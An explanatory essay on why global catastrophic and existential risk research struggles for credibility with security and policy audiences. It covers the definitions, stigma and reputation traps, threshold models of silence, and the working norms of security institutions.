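# Making existential and global catastrophic risk research credible to security and policy audiences

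## What is global catastrophic risk research, and who are its security audiences?

Global catastrophic risk research is the study of events that could seriously harm human civilisation across the world. The usual examples are large-scale nuclear war, pandemics, asteroid impacts, extreme climate change, and the failure or misuse of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The researchers include philosophers, biologists, climate modellers, computer scientists and policy analysts, many of them at universities or small non-profit institutes. Unlike specialists in a single danger, such as nuclear weapons or infectious disease, they study the dangers as a class, compare them, and ask which could end civilisation or the species. Only governments can do much of what they recommend, and it often falls to the parts of government that deal with security. Officials there have often found the subject eccentric,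 even in institutions that plan for nuclear war.

### Three terms that sound alike

Specialists disagree about how bad an event has to be to count as a global catastrophe, so an official who asks what the subject covers can get thresholds that differ by a factor of eighty. *Averting Global Catastrophe*, Patrick and Evanoff's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations (an American foreign-policy think tank), sets out the competing definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković suggested that 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of losses would surely qualify and that 10,000 deaths would not, but they drew no exact line between the two. In 2016 the Global Challenges Foundation, which works on these risks, proposed the death of at least a tenth of the world's population, which now means about 800 million people. AIDS, which has killed an estimated 35 million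 people, meets the lower threshold but not the higher one, and Patrick and Evanoff are inclined to leave it out.

The stricter term, existential risk, is the older of the two. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are global and terminal, meaning that the outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Extinction is therefore only one form of existential catastrophe. Others would include a permanent collapse of civilisation and a worldwide dictatorship that never ended.

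The definition also excludes much that most people would call the end of the world. Bostrom placed a world war with conventional weapons among the endurable risks, since humanity could eventually recover from it. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that this sets the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high". A defence planner might well agree, because the worst case they plan for can count as an endurable risk.

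Politicians and officials use "existential threat" to mean a threat to the survival of a particular state rather than of humanity. This usage follows from their job, since EBSCO's *National Security*, a reference article, describes the central responsibility of the nation state as "its own survival". Skeptic magazine searched digitised books and dated the phrase to the late 1950s, when it most likely described the danger of thermonuclear war. The search also showed a steep rise in its use after the attacks of 11 September 2001. If that guess about its origin is right, the phrase first described the one danger for which the national and human meanings nearly coincide.

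They have since diverged widely. *Existential threats*, an opinion piece in the Pakistani newspaper Daily Times, lists recent uses of the term, including Israel's view of Iran's nuclear programme and the view that Russia's posture in Ukraine endangers Europe. American officials argued for years over whether terrorism qualified. According to The Guardian, Bruce Riedel, an adviser to the Obama administration, said publicly in 2009 that the threat from al-Qaida was existential, while Vice President Joseph Biden said in 2014 that the country faced no existential threat. By 2019 the national security adviser John Bolton had applied the term to the national debt, and Foster (2019), in *The Existential Threat of Existential Threat Rhetoric*, complained that the phrase had become trite. A researcher who says "existential" to a security audience is using a word that audience has heard many times,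 usually about smaller threats.

An all-out nuclear war between the United States and Russia fits all three terms. It would threaten the survival of both states and kill enough people to pass any threshold for a global catastrophe. Bostrom also counts it as an existential risk, because nobody can be sure that it would not exterminate humanity, given the uncertain effects on climate and the chance that civilisation would collapse for good. Iraq's annexation of Kuwait in 1990 was an existential threat to a state but fits neither of the other two terms. Kuwait's government lost control of its territory for some months, but human civilisation as a whole was never in danger. A nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan falls in between. It could endanger both states and might well kill more than 10 million people, but Bostrom explicitly said that it would not be an existential risk, because humanity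 would keep its long-term potential.

### A short history of the field

People feared that humanity might destroy itself long before the field existed. After 1945 atomic scientists, and later Bertrand Russell and the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, made this fear a public cause, and in 1947 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* put a Doomsday Clock on its cover. The attempt to study all such dangers together came later. In *An Anthology of Global Risk*, Beard and Hobson (2024) trace it to a group of transhumanists, who hoped that technology would carry humanity beyond its present limits. At the turn of the century, this group feared that uncontrolled AI might destroy both that prospect and the species.

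Bostrom's 2002 paper gave the new subject its vocabulary. He remarked there that scholars had done more work on the life-habits of the dung fly than on existential risks. He also ranked the ways intelligent life might suddenly end, and the ranking shows how the subject could strike an outsider. Deliberate misuse of self-replicating nanotechnology came first, nuclear holocaust came second, and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which humanity lives came third. Bostrom conceded that some readers might think it frivolous to put this last hypothesis next to nuclear war, but he kept it because he knew of no refutation.

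The same paper addressed security policy directly. Bostrom wanted governments to gradually replace national security based on unilateral strength with an integrated international system that could prevent arms races. He also argued that powerful states should be ready, as a last resort, to act pre-emptively against a country developing a technology that could end the human species. He wrote that a vast literature on nuclear war already existed and that he had nothing to add to it.

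Institutes followed in the 2000s and 2010s. The best known are the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which has since closed, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. Much of the money came from technology fortunes. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, co-founded the Cambridge centre, and the charitable arm of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz helped fund the Oxford institute. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with each dollar given, brought in more money and researchers. People from outside these circles also joined because they thought the problem was important for other reasons. Critics have since attacked the field's methods and its dependence on a few donors.

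Global catastrophic risk research is still a small field. In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) searched an open catalogue of scholarly work in July 2024 for documents that used either "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk". They found 3,437 and kept 1,105 for review after removing unrelated material, such as medical papers in which the "existential risk" is a patient's illness. Yearly output rose from around 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. Some of these mention the subject only in passing, so fewer people must work on it full time than the totals suggest. The search also missed relevant research that uses neither phrase, which Jehn and colleagues say is the larger body of work.

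Authors in the United States and the United Kingdom account for around 60 percent of the publications, and a handful of institutes employ many of the most productive writers. No single journal covers the whole subject, so a ministry could not follow it by subscribing to just one. The review sorted the literature into ten clusters by comparing reference lists. AI receives the most attention, closely followed by climate change. Nuclear war has no cluster of its own, which Jehn and colleagues find curious, since scholars have studied it for about as long as they have studied man-made climate change. Bostrom's remark of 2002 may be part of the explanation. The field left nuclear strategy to the people already working on it, who write for different journals in a different vocabulary. As a result, the field's literature is thinnest on nuclear war, the danger that security officials know best.

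### The audiences and their powers

Security audiences are the officials, officers, legislators, staff and think-tank analysts who work on national or international security. Their powers differ so much that persuading one group may not change what another does.

| Audience | What its members can decide | What they need from others |
|---|---|---|
| Defence ministries and armed forces | War plans, the shape of forces, purchases, military research | Money from the legislature and orders from political leaders |
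| Foreign ministries | Negotiating positions, which treaties to propose | The consent of other states, and often ratification at home |
| Intelligence analysts | How likely a danger is, how strongly to warn | Tasking from above, and someone to act on the warning |
| Legislators and their staff | Laws, budgets, hearings, compulsory reports | Agencies that carry out what the law requires |
| Emergency planners | Scenarios, stockpiles, exercises | Legal powers and funds; they can rarely prevent the event itself |
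| UN bodies | Guidance, coordination, shared standards | Mandates and money from member states |
| Think tanks | What to study and whom to bring together | Someone in office who will use the work |

Formal rank is a poor guide to influence over catastrophic risk policy. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people from the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations, the European Commission, civil society and private firms. One interviewee described helping a congressional staffer make a small change to the wording of a directive. The change steered a significant sum towards ethics research relevant to catastrophic risk, although the member of Congress took no real interest in the subject. Nathan and Hyams chose interviewees for their work on AI or biotechnology, so the study covers defence and intelligence staff only indirectly.

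Some organisations now exist to reach these audiences. Global Shield, whose co-founder Rumtin Sepasspour writes for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, presses governments to adopt policies on global catastrophic risk as a whole. The Global Challenges Foundation's December 2025 report, which the World Academy of Art and Science summarises, covers two topics that defence ministries already work on, weapons of mass destruction and AI in military decision-making, as well as climate change, biodiversity collapse and asteroids.

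### Stigma and three other causes of neglect

Officials sometimes ignore this research out of prejudice, as people in the field tend to suspect, but they also ignore it for several other reasons. The word "stigma" has a fairly exact meaning that does not cover all these reasons.

In *Stigma*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1963) defined a stigma as an attribute that is "deeply discrediting", one that reduces its bearer in other people's minds from a whole and usual person to a tainted one. He was writing about disability, criminal records, race and religion, so applying the idea to a research topic stretches it, but three of his observations carry over well. The first is that whether an attribute discredits someone depends on what people expect of that person, so the same attribute can disgrace one person and confirm that another is normal. In his example, a middle-class boy walks into a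 public library without a thought, while a professional criminal recalled looking over his shoulder first in case anyone he knew saw him. Similarly, an interest in how a hundred million people might die is part of a nuclear targeting officer's job but may look alarming in a trade official.

Goffman also noticed that people infer further failings from the original one. Someone who hears that an analyst worries about human extinction may then doubt the analyst's judgement about budgets. Goffman also distinguished people whose stigma is already known from those who can still hide it. An official can easily hide an interest in extinction by leaving it off a CV or describing the work as "resilience", so a survey of open ridicule would probably miss much of the stigma's effect.

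Stigma here means damage to a person's standing that comes from association with the topic. Suppose an analyst in a defence ministry receives a careful paper on engineered pandemics and does nothing with it. She may have concluded that the danger is exaggerated, which is a disagreement about the facts. She may have had forty other papers to read that week, or no mandate to act because pandemics belong to the health ministry. Stigma is the reason only if she thinks the paper is sound and has the time and authority to circulate it, but doesn't because she does not want to be known for sending round a paper about the end of the world.

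There is good evidence that these risks are often neglected for more mundane reasons than embarrassment. When Bostrom tried to explain the neglect in 2002, he cited the novelty of the technologies, the speculative and interdisciplinary nature of the subject, and an aversion to depressing thoughts. He did not list loss of reputation. One interviewee told Nathan and Hyams that legislators are like single parents with three jobs, and a UN official said that international civil servants respond to the mandates that member states give them. Boyd and Wilson (2021) found that the New Zealand government's work on risk had not properly addressed these threats, and they proposed a dedicated central body to take charge of them. Such a body would supply a missing mandate, which would make sense even if no official had ever felt embarrassed by the topic.

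It is useful to distinguish the causes of neglect because they call for different remedies. Better evidence can settle a dispute about facts, extra staff can relieve a shortage of time, and a statute can supply a mandate. All of these may fail if the problem is stigma. The analyst in the example already had the evidence, time and authority, but she couldn't raise the subject without being penalized for it. In practice, the causes also reinforce each other. A legislator who fears ridicule will not sponsor the law that would create the mandate, and where no office has the mandate, anyone who raises the subject is stepping outside their job and seems odder for doing so. A given case of neglect therefore seldom has a single cause, and neglect alone is weak evidence of stigma.

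### The puzzle

Security institutions have planned for nuclear war since the 1940s. In the United States, the National Security Act of 1947 created the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Security Council. According to the history site Bunk, the Soviet threat then led to the growth of research centres, think tanks and university programmes on national security. People in these institutions have spent whole careers on target lists, casualty estimates and the survival of government after an attack, and their colleagues have regarded them as serious professionals.

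Nuclear war, which security institutions already study, shares most of the features that supposedly make catastrophe research strange. No two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war, so estimates of its likelihood and course rest on models and judgement, as estimates for an engineered pandemic do. It could kill hundreds of millions of people. Yet many of these institutions find it odd when someone proposes to study civilisation-ending events in general. Neither the horror of the subject nor its lack of precedent can explain this reaction, since they accept research on nuclear war, which has both.

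Terrorism shows a similar pattern. Work on mass-casualty attacks and unconventional weapons is well funded and has received enormous attention from academics and officials, but Kallenborn observes that few academics have asked whether such attacks could threaten humanity's survival. On nuclear weapons, Lewis-Jones suggests in *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity’s Survival* that deterrence policy conflates a symbolic threat to the state with an objective threat to the species. If so, an official can plan competently for nuclear war for thirty years without ever considering humanity's survival as a separate issue.

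## How does the stigma show itself, and what does it cost people?

Officials who find catastrophic risk research embarrassing seldom say so in public. Most of the evidence comes from people who work on the subject, or would like to, and who expect others to think less of them for it. They may be wrong, since people often misjudge what others think of them. Ruined careers are hard to find, although the scientists who warned of nuclear winter in the 1980s faced public attacks. The harms people describe are mostly smaller and easier to miss, such as choosing a duller phrase or leaving the subject to somebody else.

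### Laughter at the White House

On 30 March 2023 a reporter asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether the Biden administration would regulate AI, as the signatories of a new open letter wanted. According to the official transcript, the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), she gave an ordinary policy answer, citing the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the administration had released the previous October, and a "comprehensive process" across the government.

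The reporter, Peter Doocy of Fox News, then quoted an expert who believed that without an indefinite pause in AI development "literally everyone on Earth will die". He asked Jean-Pierre whether she agreed that this did not sound good. She and the room laughed, and she remarked on his delivery. Doocy said it sounded crazy and asked whether it was. She again mentioned the comprehensive process, said the administration was taking the matter very seriously, and thanked him for the drama. The transcriber marked laughter from the room four times in the exchange.

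This is weak evidence of what the White House believed, because Doocy had framed the question as a joke and the substance of her answer was the same both times. The expert, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had also made a more conditional claim than the one the room heard. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* reports that he had written that everyone would most probably die if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI in conditions "remotely like the current circumstances". Still, Doocy asked two questions about the same technology within a few minutes, and only the one about extinction got a laugh before an answer. A junior official watching would have had good reason to put regulation in her next memo and leave extinction out.

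### What policymakers told interviewers

The most direct testimony comes from 16 people in and around government whom Nathan and Hyams interviewed about AI and biotechnology. The interviews lasted 30 to 80 minutes each and took place from late 2019 through 2020, so some people spoke before Covid-19 and others in its first months. Nathan and Hyams asked open questions about the dangers of technology over the next 50 to 100 years, how well present arrangements handle them, and what hinders improvement. They then coded the transcripts and grouped the codes into four themes.

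The first theme, scepticism, refers to the interviewees' doubt that existing institutions could cope with a catastrophe. Few of them seem to have doubted the danger itself. A UN official who worked on health security said in early 2020 that if a crisis hit tomorrow it would be too late. The second theme, realism, covers great-power politics, unstable budgets and rivalry between agencies. The third, influence, is the belief that one well-placed person can do some good, often by changing the words others use to discuss a problem. The fourth, governance outside government, covers hopes for codes of conduct, scientific norms and pressure from funders and investors.

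The stigma appears in the interviewees' comments on influence and language. One had left government for a non-governmental organisation and hoped, within three to five years, to be able to describe this work to a four-star general and "not be looked at like I'm a doomsday prepper", meaning someone who stockpiles food for the collapse of society. Another, who had tried to alert decision-makers to the dangers of human-level AI, thought that talk of global catastrophic risk "scares" senior leaders and that officials who work on risk mitigation would find it "too far out". This interviewee suggested that "tail end risk mitigation" might be better received, and others in the field have proposed their own terms.

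Both of these people wanted the subject to be taken seriously, and both were predicting how somebody else would react. The general is hypothetical, and Nathan and Hyams quote nobody who admits to looking down on the research or the people who do it. The two remarks still have some value, because an expected snub can change behaviour as effectively as a real one. Someone who expects the look from the general may never ask for the meeting. But the remarks describe different reactions. The general would think the speaker a crank, whereas a frightened minister may avoid a danger he believes is real.

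Other interviewees moved away from catastrophe without seeming embarrassed. Nathan and Hyams call this the "problem-solving mindset". Early in the pandemic they asked someone who worked on British research policy about future threats from technology, and whether the answer would have been different a year before. The interviewee soon turned to practical lessons from the Covid-19 response, such as the value of a small, quick unit with little red tape and a direct link to central government. Several interviews similarly moved from what might happen to what an official could do about it with existing tools. The UN health security official showed a related distrust of grand designs, saying that turf battles and mission creep would defeat any "lovely system" someone might devise. Officials with either habit may simply regard an unsolvable problem as a poor use of time, though to an outsider they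 could seem to be refusing to think about extinction.

Ridicule is therefore a minor theme in the study. Nathan and Hyams sorted the obstacles into individual, organisational and society-wide ones, and their interviewees named no new obstacles at the individual level. At the organisational level, catastrophic risk was neglected partly because it had no settled place in policy vocabulary and partly because overstretched people let it drop "almost by accident". If stigma were the main cause of neglect, more of the sixteen interviewees would probably have mentioned it.

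The sample could mislead in either direction. Nathan and Hyams started with trusted contacts, who led them to others, and they do not claim that the group is representative. People who give an hour to academics studying catastrophe are probably friendlier to the topic than their colleagues, so the study may understate the hostility. It may also overstate how much the label matters, since the two people who worried about it were among those who knew it well. The interviews are also several years old, so a 2026 survey of practitioners is a better guide to current opinion.

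### Scientists who thought they were the exception

For *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy*, Nathan and Hyams (2022) interviewed 15 researchers who develop AI or biotechnology, with about half in each field. Four fifths worked in the United States, and more than a third were at the top of their fields. The study's four themes were the "engineering mindset", self-government by scientists, career incentives, and the role of moral considerations in choosing research.

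The engineering mindset is an interest in how things work that is strong enough to crowd out questions of policy. One senior AI researcher, who found policy boring and distressing, would have preferred not to think about it at all. A computer scientist said that colleagues knew somebody would have to build the institutions and laws to control what they were making, but regarded this as "somebody else's job". None of this is stigma, because finding governance dull is different from fearing what colleagues will say.

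Nathan and Hyams describe a pattern that bears more closely on stigma, which they call exceptionalism. The interviewees who cared about governance discussed it in detail, from screening orders for synthetic DNA to the rules on publishing dangerous findings. They also tended to present themselves as unusual, saying that their colleagues kept their heads down, had no opinion, or opposed any governance of their work. Perhaps they were right, and researchers who agree to an interview on catastrophic risk are unusual. But it is also possible that many scientists in these fields share the concern and each believes the others don't. Fifteen interviews are too few to tell which is true. The second possibility is worth taking seriously because a group in that position can stay silent for a long time even if nobody enforces the silence.

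### How ten officials can fall silent

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, by the sociologist Granovetter (1978), explains how this could happen. In his models, each person has a threshold, the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. At that point, the benefits of acting begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person. In his running example, a riot, instigators have a threshold of zero and will riot alone, while a respectable citizen, for whom arrest would be a disaster, might wait until 80 or 90 percent of the crowd has joined.

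The same reasoning applies to a ministry. In an invented example, ten officials all privately think their department should discuss the risk of human extinction. The first will say so whatever the others do. The second will speak once one colleague has spoken, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. When the first official speaks, the second follows, then the third, until all ten have spoken.

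If the second official's threshold rises from one to two, perhaps because she is up for promotion this year, the first official still speaks but nobody else does. The second and third officials are each waiting for two people to speak, and everyone else is waiting for more.

| | Thresholds of the ten officials | How many speak |
|---|---|---|
| Original department | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
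| One threshold raised by one | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |

The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6. An anonymous survey would find everyone in both departments concerned, but a visitor to their meetings would think that extinction was a routine topic in the first and one eccentric official's interest in the second. The silence is also easy to break. If an outsider whom they all respect raises the subject in the second department, two people are now speaking, so the second and third officials join in and the other seven follow. Several policymakers in the earlier interviews stressed the influence of speeches and articles by famous figures such as Henry Kissinger, and the model may explain why one such voice could matter so much.

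Real departments are more complicated, because officials listen to some colleagues more than others and talk in corridors as well as in meetings. Nobody appears to have measured such thresholds in a ministry. The example shows that widespread silence can coexist with widespread agreement. It gives no reason to think that the agreement exists in any particular department, and people who work on extinction risk have an obvious motive for assuming that it does.

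### The reputation trap

Stigma can also keep competent people from examining a question at all, because doing so would be bad for them. The philosopher Huw Price calls this a reputation trap. In 2012, while he was planning the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, he remarked that people regarded some of its intended topics as "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, and said that this was why the project mattered. Price (2022) recounts in *Risk and Scientific Reputation* that the founders decided to use Cambridge's good name to help bring neglected risks in from the fringe for long enough to find out which of them deserved attention.

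His main example is cold fusion, which is unrelated to extinction. In 1989 the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that palladium loaded with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, gave off more heat than any chemical process could explain. They attributed the heat to nuclear fusion, which normally needs temperatures like those in the sun. Many laboratories tried and failed to reproduce the result, and within a year or so the subject had become synonymous with bad science.

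From then on, in Price's account, cold fusion's bad reputation sustained itself. A scientist who looked at later results with an open mind risked acquiring the same reputation as the people who had produced them, so most scientists didn't look. Editors avoided the subject too. When two Swedish physicists proposed a mechanism for one set of results, the journal they approached declined even to send the paper out for review. Since respectable journals published almost nothing favourable, outsiders could reasonably suppose there was nothing favourable to publish. The researchers who had stayed in the field could not change this by argument, because their readers had already discounted anything they might say. By this stage the reasoning is circular, because scientists ignore new results on the grounds that cold fusion is pseudoscience, and they base that judgment on replications that failed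 decades earlier.

Even asking whether the field deserves its reputation seems to show poor judgement, and Price says he was judged this way. In 2017 a science journalist proposed one of his essays on cold fusion for an annual anthology of Australian science writing, and a physicist on the committee vetoed it. An outsider can't tell whether the physicist vetoed it because of the field's reputation or because the essay was bad.

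Some of Price's examples come from security organisations. He met technology forecasters at a large national body in Britain who could not persuade their employer to list cold fusion as a technology of possible strategic interest, even with a low probability attached. The United States Defense Intelligence Agency had written such a forecast in 2009. At a US Navy laboratory in Indian Head, Maryland, the chief scientist said that people who had tried such work over the years considered it "a career ender". His own team felt able to try it after a 2019 paper in *Nature* reported that university experiments, quietly funded by Google since about 2014, had found no sign of the effect. The Navy group nevertheless called the paper their impetus. Google's backing had done more to make the question respectable, even with a negative result, than years of positive claims from researchers who were already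 stigmatised.

### Why catastrophe makes it costlier

Ordinary science can usually recover from a reputation trap. When Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, colleagues laughed at them. Patients had worse treatment until medicine accepted the idea, and the two later won a Nobel Prize. But if a warning about a new route to a pandemic takes twenty years to be accepted, the pandemic may happen first. Such a warning will probably also start with a poor reputation. The danger is new and there is hardly any data, so whoever raises it has to speculate, and scientists tend to think badly of speculation.

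Price adds an argument from the philosopher Heather Douglas about the consequences of error. Emergency room doctors accept many false alarms to miss as few heart attacks as possible. A criminal court does the opposite and lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Each institution sets its standard of evidence according to which mistake it considers worse. For a possible catastrophe, a false positive wastes some time and money, but a false negative could do enormous harm.

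In symbols, let p be the probability that the warning is sound, L the loss that an investigation could then prevent, and C the cost of investigating. Investigation is worthwhile if

p × L > C, or equivalently p > C / L.

If a review costs $1 million and could avert a $10 billion loss, it breaks even when the warning has a one in ten thousand chance of being right. These figures are illustrative, and they assume that a successful review would avert the loss, which is often the weakest part of the argument. An official can therefore believe that a warning is almost certainly wrong and still have good reason to pay for the review. The reputation trap stops her from doing so, because her own standing suffers while the benefit goes to everyone.

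### The case for the filter

Price concedes that reputation is indispensable to science as an aid to quality control, and his centre's own funding application acknowledged that far more fringe ideas have failed than succeeded. An analyst with forty papers to read cannot check the calculations in all of them, so she looks at who wrote them and where they appeared. Most of the time this serves her well.

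The inequality above doesn't help her much either. Anyone can make L as large as they like by claiming that civilisation is at stake, and a crank will do so more readily than a careful researcher. If every such claim led to a review, the reviews would soon use up the budget, and she would still have to decide which warning to read first. She would probably choose by reputation.

Cold fusion is also an awkward example, because people may well have been right to dismiss it. Price became interested in 2011 through Andrea Rossi, an Italian engineer who said he had a working reactor. Rossi sued his American backer for refusing to pay him an 89 million dollar success fee, then withdrew the case in a settlement, and Price came to accept that there was evidence of dishonesty. Price had bet several sceptics, at long odds, that Rossi or a rival inventor would produce fairly convincing evidence within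 three years. In 2019 three physicists judged that neither had, and Price lost. In his 2022 paper he still gave at least 80 percent credence to the claims of a Japanese company in the same business. People who had dismissed the subject on reputation alone, some without reading any papers, had done better on those bets than Price, who had followed it for years.

Price replies that he was defending a lower standard all along. He was arguing that cold fusion deserves serious attention, for which he thinks a 5 percent chance would be ample, and the judges were more open to this than some of his opponents were. The distinction is fair, and Google's decision to spend money on the question supports it. But the case then shows only that a trap can exist, not that anyone has lost anything because of this one, since cold fusion has not yet produced a useful energy source.

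In catastrophic risk research, it matters whether gatekeepers are judging a paper's quality or its subject. An editor who rejects a paper on engineered pandemics because its estimates are worthless is controlling quality. If he rejects it because it mentions extinction, he will lose good papers along with bad ones, and after a few years good researchers will have stopped submitting them.

### Self-censorship among nuclear scholars

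Scholars of nuclear weapons have the respectability that the wider field lacks, but they may give up some candour for it. Pelopidas (2016), in *Nuclear Weapons Scholarship as a Case of Self-Censorship in Security Studies*, argues that security scholars who write about these weapons are particularly prone to censor themselves, and that this is harmful. According to PolicyBristol's *What is the nature of the responsibility of a nuclear scholar*, a blog post on the same theme, if scholars discuss only the options that officials already find realistic, the public hears little about the ethics and politics of existing policy, and officials never encounter ideas outside their comfort zone. Elites may also conclude that radical alternatives are impossible, even though the scholars do not privately believe this.

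Donors with an interest in the existing nuclear order pay for much of the analysis. The 2016 piece is an essay, but a later article, *No such thing as a free donation?*, is a systematic test of whether this money encourages the self-censorship. Egeland and Pelopidas surveyed the funding of 45 of the world's leading think tanks and interviewed people who knew the field. Effectively all the think tanks had taken money from companies that make nuclear weapons systems or from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence. Egeland and Pelopidas concluded that the money had real effects on intellectual freedom.

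The survey alone could not have shown this. If every think tank takes the money, there is no unfunded group to compare them with, and donors may simply prefer analysts who already agree with them. The conclusion therefore rests mainly on the interviews, and people who feel constrained may be more willing than others to give one. Even so, the finding could help explain why security institutions accept nuclear war as a subject. Analysts can discuss the deaths of hundreds of millions of people without being taken for doomsday preppers, but on this account they learn not to suggest that the weapons or the policy of deterrence should be abandoned. A catastrophic risk researcher who took a job at one of these think tanks might escape the look from the general but find it unwise to reach certain conclusions.

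## Which working norms make the subject look out of place?

A security official can find a paper on human extinction out of place without thinking less of its author. Officials receive more warnings than they can act on and use working habits to choose among them. Each habit has a sensible purpose, but research on catastrophes conflicts with several of them.

In a blog post for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (*Addendum*, 2012), a writer on defence policy compared Bostrom's account of existential risk with Washington's talk of existential threats and found the two "completely out of sync". One post from 2012 is weak evidence of how Washington as a whole thinks, but the writer was not arguing for a radical change in national security policy and so had little reason to exaggerate the gap.

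### States and their enemies

Security scholars call the thing to be protected the referent object. For a defence ministry, it is a particular state, with its territory and citizens. This keeps the ministry accountable, because the people who pay for it can ask whether they are safer and vote out a government that fails them, whereas humanity as a whole cannot hold any ministry to account in this way.

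The norm of protecting a state's own citizens should still cover most of these risks, since anything that killed everyone would kill those citizens too, as the CNAS writer pointed out. But it leaves out the harm to foreigners and to people not yet born, which for Bostrom is nearly all of the harm. Ministries also find it hard to recognize dangers that their own state helps to create. *A New Vision of National Security*, in Issues in Science and Technology, makes this point about climate change, which is partly self-inflicted for countries that have long burned fossil fuels.

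People have tried to widen the referent object before. *National, Societal, and Human Security* (Daase 2010) traces how the concept of security has expanded over roughly fifty years. One result was "human security", which concerns the safety of individual people. The CNAS writer thought human security was closer to existential risk than national security is, but noted that some analysts find it too vague to put into practice.

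Analysts also judge a threat by an adversary's intentions and capabilities, which lets them ignore most of the world's weapons. French missiles could destroy American cities, but American planners don't worry about them because France has no intention of attacking. This test doesn't suit an asteroid or a virus that spreads from bats to people, since neither has intentions. *PLAN E*, a climate strategy from Marine Corps University, works around this problem by describing climate change as a "hyperthreat" with "warlike destructive capabilities". Treating the climate as a kind of enemy makes it easier for officers to discuss but may also suggest that the remedy is military.

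Security planners often give more weight to an enemy's capability than to its intent. Cohn (1987), in *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals*, describes the reasoning she heard during a year among American nuclear strategists. Since nobody could be certain what Soviet leaders intended, the planners prepared as if the Soviets meant to use every weapon they had. Cohn thought this led planners to believe in their own worst cases. The same reasoning means that security institutions will spend heavily on an unlikely disaster if an enemy has the means to cause it.

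### Time, money and something to do

The CNAS writer remarked that the average administration is fully occupied with keeping its security policy valid for one year. Bostrom's timescale is the billion years or so that the Earth may stay habitable. Short planning cycles keep officials from following plans based on outdated assumptions and let a new government change course, but they also exclude any danger that is unlikely in a single year. Defence ministries plan decades ahead when they buy submarines, but those purchases come with a contract, a shipyard and a delivery date to hold their attention.

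Governments divide mandates and budgets so that somebody is answerable for each task and two agencies do not pay for the same thing. But this gives an agency a reason to resist a good remedy if the money would go to someone else. The RAND Corporation, a think tank funded by the US Air Force, was wary of civil defence against nuclear war in the 1950s, for example. Louis Menand, in a New Yorker article reproduced by Daily Kos, attributes this to the fact that money spent on fallout shelters was money the Air Force would not get. President Eisenhower also opposed shelters, partly because of the cost and partly because he doubted that anyone could survive a nuclear war. An engineered pandemic would involve health, defence and intelligence agencies, and each could regard the cost as another's responsibility. This is one reason some governments now assess risks across agencies.

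Officials also prefer problems they can do something about, which Nathan and Hyams called a problem-solving mindset. The CNAS writer noted that Washington had argued at length about how to fight insurgents, but in 2012 it had no rival camps arguing for interceptors or solar sails as ways to deflect an asteroid. This preference can perpetuate itself, because people don't develop options for a danger they don't discuss, and the lack of options then becomes a reason not to discuss it.

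The same writer partly defended leaving such problems alone. No government planned the Industrial Revolution, which ended the old cycle of population growth overtaking the food supply, and some existential problems may likewise be solved without central planning. That is plausible for dangers that develop over decades, but less reassuring for a pandemic, where the useful decisions have to be made before the outbreak or within weeks of it.

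### Evidence and argument

Intelligence analysts trust intercepted messages, satellite photographs and past wars more than a chain of reasoning. This is reasonable, because a clever person can construct an argument for almost any threat. But the habit excludes most routes to extinction, because they involve events that have never happened and that nobody is plotting.

Nuclear strategy would fail the same test. According to Cohn, mathematicians, economists and a few political scientists invented most of deterrence theory, and its practitioners judged it by its internal logic rather than by comparing it with events. She also cites widely varying official casualty estimates for a "surgically clean" strike, meaning one on weapons and command centres that would supposedly do little other harm. The Office of Technology Assessment projected 2 million to 20 million immediate deaths, a 1975 Defense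 Department study estimated 18.3 million, and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, using different assumptions, estimated 50 million.

The highest of these figures is 25 times the lowest. An official who accepts them as professional work cannot consistently dismiss an estimate for an engineered pandemic just because its range is wide, though there may be other reasons to distrust it. The CNAS writer made a similar complaint about Washington's own standards. The writer said that Bostrom had at least explained that he ranked dangers by scope, severity and probability, while people who claimed the world had become more dangerous over the previous twenty years had not said how they measured danger.

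### Two years in the post

Short postings matter most when a danger is both rare and very large. For example, a hypothetical catastrophe might have a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening in any year and kill 800 million people. Nobody can measure such a chance precisely, but the example works as long as the chance is small. If it is the same every year, the probability of at least one catastrophe in n years is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

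| Period | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Two-year posting | 0.2% |
| Four-year presidential term | 0.4% |
| Fifty years | 4.9% |
| Eighty-year lifetime | 7.7% |

An official who ignores this danger for two years has a 99.8 percent chance of moving on before anything happens. If she works on it instead, she will almost certainly have nothing to show for it, because nobody can point to a catastrophe she prevented. If 25 officials in a row neglected the danger over fifty years, at the same odds, there is about a 95 percent chance that all of them would leave with good records.

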